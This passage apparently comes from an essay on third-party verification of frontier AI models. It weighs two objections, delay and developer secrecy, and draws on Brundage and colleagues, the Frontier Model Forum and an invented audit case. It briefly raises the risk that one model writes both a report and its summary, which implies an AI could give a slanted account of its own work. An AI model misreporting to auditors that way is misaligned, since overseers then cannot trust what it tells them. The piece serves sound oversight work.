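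Delay is a more serious objection, because developers change their models often. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, so a slow verifier may confirm a model that nobody will release. But much of the work can be fast. In the benchmark by Lee and colleagues, the agents took 1,943 hours to produce their papers and the AI judge took 63 hours to grade them. In the invented case, five people could do the reading in one day. Negotiating access may take longer than the checks, so the developer and the verifier should agree on access before there is a result to confirm.

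Secrecy can make some reruns impossible. The Frontier Model Forum points out that a full replication might reveal a developer's methods or require infrastructure that the developer can't safely share. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, on the developer's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. They also suggest AI-written summaries, but these would be a poor choice if the same model wrote both the report and the summary.

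In the invented case, the secrecy objection is weak. The outsiders need to ask the model 600 sets of questions, and the verifier needs the hash of a file. The developer can allow both without revealing the model's weights or how it changed the training.
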